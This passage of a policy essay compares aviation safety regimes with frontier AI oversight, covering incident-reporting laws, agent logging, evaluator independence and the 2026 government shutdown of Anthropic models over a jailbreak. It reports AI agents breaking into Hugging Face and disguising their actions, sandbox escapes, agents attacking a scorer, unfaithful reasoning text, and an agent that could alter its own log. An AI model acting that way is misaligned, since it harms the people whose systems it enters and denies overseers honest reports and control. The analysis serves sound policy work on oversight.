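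Both boards would concentrate on computer security. Markey's would cover federal civilian systems and others, particularly those that support critical infrastructure, so it isn't clear that it could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Neither would help much with a chatbot that gives slightly harmful medical advice. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for a system for collecting reports of harm from AI after release, as regulators already do in healthcare and transport, because many risks become apparent only in use.

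### What the law counts as an incident

Aviation's duty to notify the NTSB depends on facts that are easy to establish, such as a death or substantial damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a more demanding definition. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
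- a catastrophic risk, defined much as in the FRONTIER Act, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in didn't injure anybody, so only the last of these could apply. The agents disguised some of their actions during a hacking test. Lawyers could argue about whether that test was meant to provoke deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The most closely studied AI incident of 2026 may therefore have fallen outside the main American law on reporting AI incidents.

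New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition but has a shorter deadline. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice gives the deadlines. The code fits the Hugging Face case better because it specifically covers cyberattacks involving a model. But the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released.

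The AI Incident Reporting Act, a pending federal bill from Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, would let the Commerce Department choose which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

| Scheme | Reportable event | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
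|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Duty in force; the code is voluntary |
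| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous activity above thresholds set by the Commerce Department | 7 days | Bill |
| SAFE | Unauthorised access, exposed data, continued probing and some near misses | 4 business days | Voluntary draft |

The Frontier Model Forum's slides warn against deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis. This concern is fair for a full report but not for a first notice. An airline notifies the NTSB before anybody knows the cause, and the EU code similarly provides for a short first report and a fuller one later.

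A shorter deadline also does little good if the developer hasn't noticed the breach. Anthropic publicly disclosed its three breaches within about a week of finding them, so a 72-hour rule would have informed officials only a few days before the public. Requiring developers to search the logs of risky tests would have saved much more time.

### A flight recorder for agents

Those searches depend on developers keeping good logs. An AI agent runs inside a harness, which is the software that gives it instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the flight recorder, because it can see everything the agent is doing. A log that would satisfy an investigator should contain:

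- the exact model version, its standing instructions and the safeguards in use;
- every prompt, file and web page that the agent read, since any of them might have set off the behaviour;
- each tool call, with its time and result;
- the accounts and permissions the agent used, and any messages it exchanged with other agents;
- the model's step-by-step reasoning text;
- anything a person did to approve, correct or stop the agent.

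SAFE's draft also calls for companies to preserve credentials. A log of working passwords would be worth stealing, so recording which password an agent used would be safer than recording the password itself.

An airliner carries its recorders, and the NTSB can take them after a crash, but an AI agent's records may be scattered. If a bank runs its own harness around a hosted model, the model's developer has the prompts and answers, but only the bank knows what the tool calls did to its systems. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may keep no log. An agent that takes over the computer holding its log may be able to alter the log, so the harness has to send a copy promptly to a machine the agent can't reach.

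Storage is a minor problem for ordinary conversations. At a billion conversations a day and 10 kilobytes each, a developer would need 10 terabytes a day:

10^9 × 10^4 bytes = 10^13 bytes

That comes to about 3.7 petabytes a year, which is affordable for a company that spends billions on data centres.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, EU law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and some business customers insist that the developer keep nothing. Developers also treat full reasoning text as a trade secret, because rivals could use it to train their own models. If a chatbot helped someone with a biological weapon, the log might contain instructions for making it.

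US law on cockpit voice recordings offers a workable compromise. A court can order the release of a recording only if the published transcript and other available evidence wouldn't allow a fair trial. The court must then restrict who hears it, and any part it admits as evidence stays under seal. The NTSB can still refer to the recording in its recommendations. Congress could protect agent logs in the same way, so that investigators get the whole log while litigants and the public get only what they need.

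Even a complete log shows what a model did much better than why it did it. Investigators can see that an agent copied a password at 2.14 a.m., but the reasoning written beside that step may be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. Later models may differ, but investigators can't assume that the written reasoning fully explains what a model did.

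AI investigators have one great advantage over the NTSB, which can't put the same crew through the same flight again. If the developer has kept the model, investigators can rerun it from the same starting point and change one thing at a time. Suppose an agent attacks the scorer in 120 of 1,000 reruns when its task is impossible, but in only 3 of 1,000 when the task has a solution. The impossible task is clearly part of the cause, even if the agent gave a different reason. To find out how the model learned this behavior, the investigators would also need its training records and earlier checkpoints.

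### What could start now

Logging looks easiest to require for developers' own tests and training runs, where many of the 2026 breaches happened. The developer controls the whole system there, and the logs contain little private customer information. The rule would have to specify how long developers keep both the logs and the model version. It should also make it a crime to destroy either after an incident, just as it is already a crime to hide aircraft wreckage.

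A near-miss exchange could also start soon, but it would need OpenAI and Anthropic as members and a neutral body to hold the reports, as MITRE does for airlines. It would also need a law that protects those who report. A regulator could waive fines for an inadvertent near miss that a company reported within ten days, but still order repairs. Anyone harmed should still be able to sue using the underlying facts. Otherwise, companies could avoid liability just by reporting quickly. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an escape counts as inadvertent when the developer had deliberately switched off safeguards for a test.

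Individual employees also need a way to report, because the engineer who notices a problem often isn't the person who decides whether the company admits it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who disclose serious dangers. But a near-miss system should collect minor sandbox escapes, which may not be serious enough for that protection.

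An independent investigation board would take longer, since Congress has to create it and the board has to hire people who understand the models. A board with Markey's subpoena power wouldn't have to let a developer set the scope of its work or remove information from its report, as METR did at OpenAI. But the power to demand documents may not include the power to run an unreleased model, so the law should explicitly allow investigators to do so, under secure conditions at the developer's offices if necessary. The developer's engineers could help, as parties do in NTSB investigations, and the board would write the analysis.

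SAFE's definition of a reportable event is the best starting point for all of these schemes. An outsider can check whether an agent entered a system without permission, but California's test of a "materially" increased catastrophic risk leaves the first judgement to the company that has most to lose from reporting. A definition based on the event would let a board open a case as soon as a break-in was discovered, before anybody had agreed on how dangerous it was.

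## Who should do the checking: the state, the developer or outside evaluators?

An investigation board starts work after something has gone wrong, so someone else has to check the product beforehand. In American aviation, that person usually works for the manufacturer, an arrangement regulators call delegation. Delegation is the part of the aviation system that failed most publicly, in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

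### How the FAA delegates

Federal law lets the FAA authorise qualified people outside the government to make findings on its behalf, such as whether a part meets a particular rule. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do it too. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, and a manufacturer's engineers often know a system far better than any official could.

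In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it delegate to companies as well as to individual engineers. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, who decide whether designs and parts comply with the rules. Boeing pays the members of its unit, called authorised representatives during the MAX project, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they make these decisions. The FAA was meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

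Manufacturers now do more than 90 per cent of aircraft certification work, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, which cites Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). In *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, the aviation writer Christine Negroni describes official charts showing that Boeing's share of the MAX's certification plans rose from about a third to nearly 90 per cent in three years. A high share could be acceptable if the FAA kept the most dangerous tenth of the work, but it has to know which tenth that is and have enough people to supervise the rest. A 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODAs.

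### How MCAS became more dangerous

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose back down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

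Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. In March 2016, its managers approved a redesign that made the software also work at low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Each activation could now move it by up to 2.5 degrees instead of about 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

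The House Transportation Committee, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), sets out what Boeing's staff knew:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.
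- In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them.

The committee's investigators found no evidence that the representatives told the FAA about the simulator result or the 2013 plan, and the representative who raised the 2016 concerns did not pass them on. Not all of these omissions broke a rule. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA required pilots of earlier 737s to train in a simulator, and Southwest had firm orders for 200.

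The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing mentioned it at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the redesign that made MCAS more powerful, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

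### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia flew with a faulty replacement sensor, and MCAS began pushing its nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

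On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight with 157 people on board. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people in all. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

### What the inquiries found

Boeing and the FAA had mostly followed the procedures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had correctly applied the changed product rule, which let Boeing amend an old type certificate. It found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects or how the crew would cope with them.

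The Department of Transportation OIG similarly concluded in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its members were independent enough. A June 2026 copy of the OIG's page still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the changed product rule.

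The House committee's report is harsher and accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But some of its best evidence comes from Boeing's own 2016 survey, in which 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

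The FAA came under pressure too. In a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of its aircraft certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. The House report describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own experts on the 787's lightning protection. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that, even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

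Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but made several changes:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical information, including systems that can act on the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA approves individual members of an ODA unit and gives them an FAA adviser they can talk to.
- Supervisors who interfere with the unit's work face civil penalties.
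- Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through decisions about pay and layoffs.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline didn't need. Nobody died, though several people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had opened the plug to repair rivets and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. They left no record of opening it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision, and also faulted the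 FAA's oversight.

Delegation doesn't explain why nobody caught this mistake, because the FAA's own inspectors had approved the aircraft for delivery. The agency had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019. The inspectors couldn't see that the bolts were missing because a cabin panel covered the area, and the paperwork gave them no reason to look. A government inspector who arrives at the end of the process depends on the company's records almost as much as the company's own inspector does.

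After the accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. It renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025 and raised the cap to 42 that October. Since July 2026, after the alternating-weeks trial, Boeing has again issued airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft. The FAA has returned much of the routine work to Boeing in steps that let the agency compare results.

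### Three ways to lose control of a check

The MAX and the door plug suggest that delegation is likely to fail in three circumstances.

The regulator may not understand what it has delegated. The FAA could not ask good questions about MCAS because it did not know how the system had changed. It had the legal power to take the assessment back, but officials had no reason to do so because MCAS looked like a small addition to an old system.

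The checkers may depend on the company they check. Boeing controlled the pay and careers of the employees who checked the MAX on the FAA's behalf, and anyone who held up the plane would have had to explain the delay to a boss with a deadline. Most of them were probably honest and competent, since they did spot the main dangers, but they raised their concerns with colleagues at Boeing instead of with the FAA.

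Finally, the company may present a large change as a minor one. Each step in the development of MCAS looked manageable, but Boeing described those steps itself and would have had to pay for closer scrutiny.

### Who checks frontier models

The FAA can delegate checks to companies through an ODA only because it has rules and can refuse a certificate. Governments have mostly not taken on the job of checking AI systems, so they have not delegated it to developers. AI developers decide for themselves which tests to run, and largely set the terms on which they invite outsiders to take part.

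The main US government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Policy* says the company already submits its models to CAISI and to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment. The best-known private evaluator is METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

| Checker | Who pays | Access to models | Can it stop a release? |
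|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety team | The developer | Potentially complete, from training onwards | Only if the company's managers have given it that power |
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Models that developers submit voluntarily | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Models that developers submit voluntarily | No |
| METR | Mainly donors | By agreement with each developer | No |

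The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. METR is much smaller and doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning and some background information, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Outside evaluators also have little time. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, and Apollo didn't finish its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

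The federal law OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would require a CAISI review before a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. CAISI's staffing would therefore limit how much the review mattered. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it was evaluating, because they have the models, the techniques and most of the talent. This looks a lot like the FAA's reliance on Boeing when it reviewed MCAS.

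But the number of people needed isn't enormous. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks a government evaluator could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private ones. One model from each every 60 days makes about 30 reviews a year. If each review takes 16 specialists six weeks, and a specialist works 45 weeks a year, the agency needs

30 × 16 × 6 ÷ 45 = 64 specialists

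The agency would need other staff to invent new tests and investigate odd results. A government that wanted such an agency could afford one, although it would have to compete with the developers' salaries.

### Auditors by law and by promise

Several states have considered rules for outside checks. OpenAI's blueprint, modeled partly on Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws on frontier AI, would have large developers hire an outside auditor every year. Khan objects that the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. On that basis, an auditor could have given Boeing's handling of the changed product rule a clean report.

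California lawmakers have proposed two other approaches. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification, but certifiers would have been selling legal protection, and developers would have preferred whichever one offered the easiest terms. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register would help people find out who was auditing AI, but it wouldn't establish that an auditor could recognise a dangerous model.

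The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for an external auditor as well as internal controls and a board committee. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could change auditors and risk only bad publicity. The clause may still be useful if it leads companies that have never had such an auditor to bring one in.

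The pledge to embed evaluators could go further. In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present during training could learn of a change when engineers make it rather than months later. Such early notice would have helped with both MCAS and the door plug. But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may come to share their outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site. AI evaluators could rotate too, but more often, because AI companies change faster than power plants.

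### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Anthropic's framework suggests keeping evaluators honest through licences, random assignment, pooled funding and broad freedom to publish. Good evidence from outside AI supports some of these measures.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator on a large experiment, which they published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For some factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

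A simple example shows why assignment matters. Suppose that three of four evaluators each miss 10 per cent of serious problems and the fourth misses half. A developer that can choose will take the fourth, so half of its serious problems get through. If an agency assigns evaluators at random, the average falls to 20 per cent:

(10 + 10 + 10 + 50) ÷ 4 = 20

Having the agency assign evaluators works only if there are several competent ones to choose from. If only one organisation can properly test for biological weapons risks, the agency has nobody else to assign.

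Pooled funding removes the most obvious form of dependence if the law sets the payments and developers can't shrink the fund when they dislike the findings. Evaluators still depend on the developer's cooperation for useful access, and many of their staff could double their pay by moving to the company they are testing. Anthropic mentions cooling-off periods before evaluators take such jobs. These would help, but they might put off people who don't want to rule out a job in industry.

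Licensing is meant to deal with incompetence, but the agency issuing licences must itself be able to tell good work from bad. Even the FAA doesn't regularly reassess the skills of its engineers and inspectors after hiring them, according to Flying's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety’s Workforce Oversight*. A practical licence test for AI would give applicants a model with deliberately hidden faults and count how many they find.

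Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators could publish their concerns about the risk report and the developer's conduct, but not confidential details. This would protect evaluators who want to speak up, but those who are free to stay silent can still be pressured to do so. Boeing's representatives needed a duty to tell the regulator for the same reason. Evaluators should have to report any serious disagreement to the agency within a few days, including the confidential parts they can't publish.

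Even if evaluators were licensed, randomly assigned and generously funded, a developer could still present a large change as a small one. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer is the first to judge whether a model has changed enough to need a new system card, so an evaluator might never hear about a model that needed attention. Developers should therefore have to give evaluators a list of every change since the last full review, including changes the developer considers trivial, so that evaluators can choose some to test.

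The repeat measurements in Gujarat would be the hardest part to copy, because no instrument can measure how dangerous a model is in the way a second team could measure pollution from the same chimney. A government team could still rerun a random sample of the tests and look for abilities the evaluators had missed. This would at least make it risky to submit a careless report.

### The case for letting developers check

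There is also a good argument for leaving most of the checking to developers. Their staff know what went into a model and can watch it throughout training, while outsiders usually see it near the end. In the MAX case, people inside Boeing asked about the single sensor three years before the first crash. If the FAA had done all the checking, it's possible that nobody would have asked. Delegation also has a good record apart from the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that only one passenger had died in a US airliner accident in more than ten years, while manufacturers were doing much of the certification work.

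Government evaluators have their own biases. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss at will, and the short-lived export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how suddenly the government can act. An administration could use a safety review to punish a company it disliked or to approve a favoured company's models without proper scrutiny. Anthropic's framework includes a reasonable protection against this, requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike. Publishing the tests' pass marks beforehand would also help, wherever this didn't make cheating easier.

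For weapons, though, the state has knowledge that a private company can't easily get. Government scientists may know from classified work which step in making a pathogen most people fail at, and can check whether a model helps with it. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this do not yet exist in usable form, so these checks would take some time to set up.

The best arrangement is probably for developers to run most of the tests, for outside evaluators whom they neither choose nor pay to review the results, and for a government team to do the weapons tests and recheck a sample of everything else. The employees who run the developer's tests should be able to raise concerns directly with the agency and have legal protection when they do. The government should build its team first. The FAA could return work to Boeing in stages because its inspectors could do the same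 work and compare the results, and no AI agency can yet do that with a frontier developer's tests.

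## Can a government ground an AI model?

A government can still order a product out of service if it turns out to be dangerous after passing every check. In June 2026 the US government did this to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using a law that Congress wrote for exports.

### The 737 MAX order of March 2019

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Regulators in dozens of countries had already grounded it while the FAA still insisted the aircraft was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

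The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relies on a law that lets the head of the agency act at once in an emergency "related to safety in air commerce". This standard is loose, and the FAA did not yet know why the planes had crashed. It acted because wreckage from Ethiopia and satellite tracking data suggested that the two flights were similar, and it published that reason with the order. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their certificates, and anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

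The order named two models, and every airline knew how many it had. American Airlines had 24, and a flight-tracking site showed about three dozen MAX aircraft in the air when President Trump announced the ban (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Those planes could finish their flights. After that, the FAA allowed them to fly only without passengers, for storage, repairs and tests.

The law also required the FAA to start work on the underlying problem immediately. Before it lifted the order in November 2020, the agency confirmed a common cause, proposed repairs, considered public comments and approved a design change, according to its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Airlines had to make the repairs and retrain their pilots before the planes could carry passengers again.

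### Four days from release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work on software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the problem on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

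The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, by then an adviser to the administration, said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government imposed the controls "reluctantly". A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a threat. Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

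### An export ban that reached Americans

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

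Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. When Amodei realised what the letter meant and called him back that night, Lutnick told him that taking the models offline was the goal, according to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

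Anthropic said that Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models kept working, which limited the disruption, but security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The European Union secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

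Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that government evaluators at CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

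### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Amazon's researchers used it to find several vulnerabilities and to get code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

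If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. That is an awkward defence, though. An aviation regulator would not excuse a fault in one type of aircraft just because eight others had it too. It would ground all nine if the fault was serious and none if it was minor. The Commerce Department grounded one company's models and left the rest in service.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Officials also had older worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications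 firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut that firm off quickly when asked.

The government could fairly argue that on 12 June nobody knew how far the jailbreak would go, and that a model can be restored in three weeks but a successful attack on a bank can't be undone. The FAA also acted on a possibility in 2019, but it then had to establish the cause and justify the repairs in public. The dispute over Fable 5 shows why that matters. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", while the official says CAISI told the company its first changes weren't good enough. Both statements may be true, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but outsiders can't judge without the test results.

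### The missing standard

| | 737 MAX, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Emergency orders for air safety | Export controls |
| Evidence | Two crashes that killed 346 people | A jailbreak with no known victims |
| Who had to stop | US airlines, and anyone flying the aircraft in the US | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice |
| Stated reason | Published with the order | No details in the letter, which reached the public through Bloomberg |
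| Legal challenge | Set out in the order, with a 60-day limit | A customer sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers |
| Conditions for return | Repairs and pilot training, after public comment | Settled in private talks |
| Time out of service | 20 months | 19 days |

A nineteen-day grounding is short for an aircraft, but it would cover almost 40 per cent of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead.

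Lawyers doubt that the export rules extend this far. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that one of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. His larger complaint, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises it, is that no coherent legal framework governs when the government should use this power or by what standard.

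Kessler confirmed that other departments did not review the letter before it went out and said no such review was required. He also told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review set up on 2 June. That makes the review less voluntary, because a company that refuses it might receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, on the same day Mythos 5 began to return.

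Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A published scale would help by making officials and companies argue about the same thing, as the FAA's classes of failure do.

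Under the first criterion, if each developer measures its model against the tools already available, every slightly worse jailbreak can look like a small addition even as the total danger grows. A regulator should also compare each jailbreak with a fixed level of harm.

### A judge or the Department of Homeland Security

Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model. Had the bill been law in June, they would have had to show the judge their tests, and Anthropic could have replied with its results from weaker models. This process would be fairer, though the judge would need technical help and secure access to classified evidence. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so the court need not be much slower than the Commerce Department was.

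On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. They complained that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has two coverage tests. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model, cut off users and shut it down completely.

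The Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The incidents are:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
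- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

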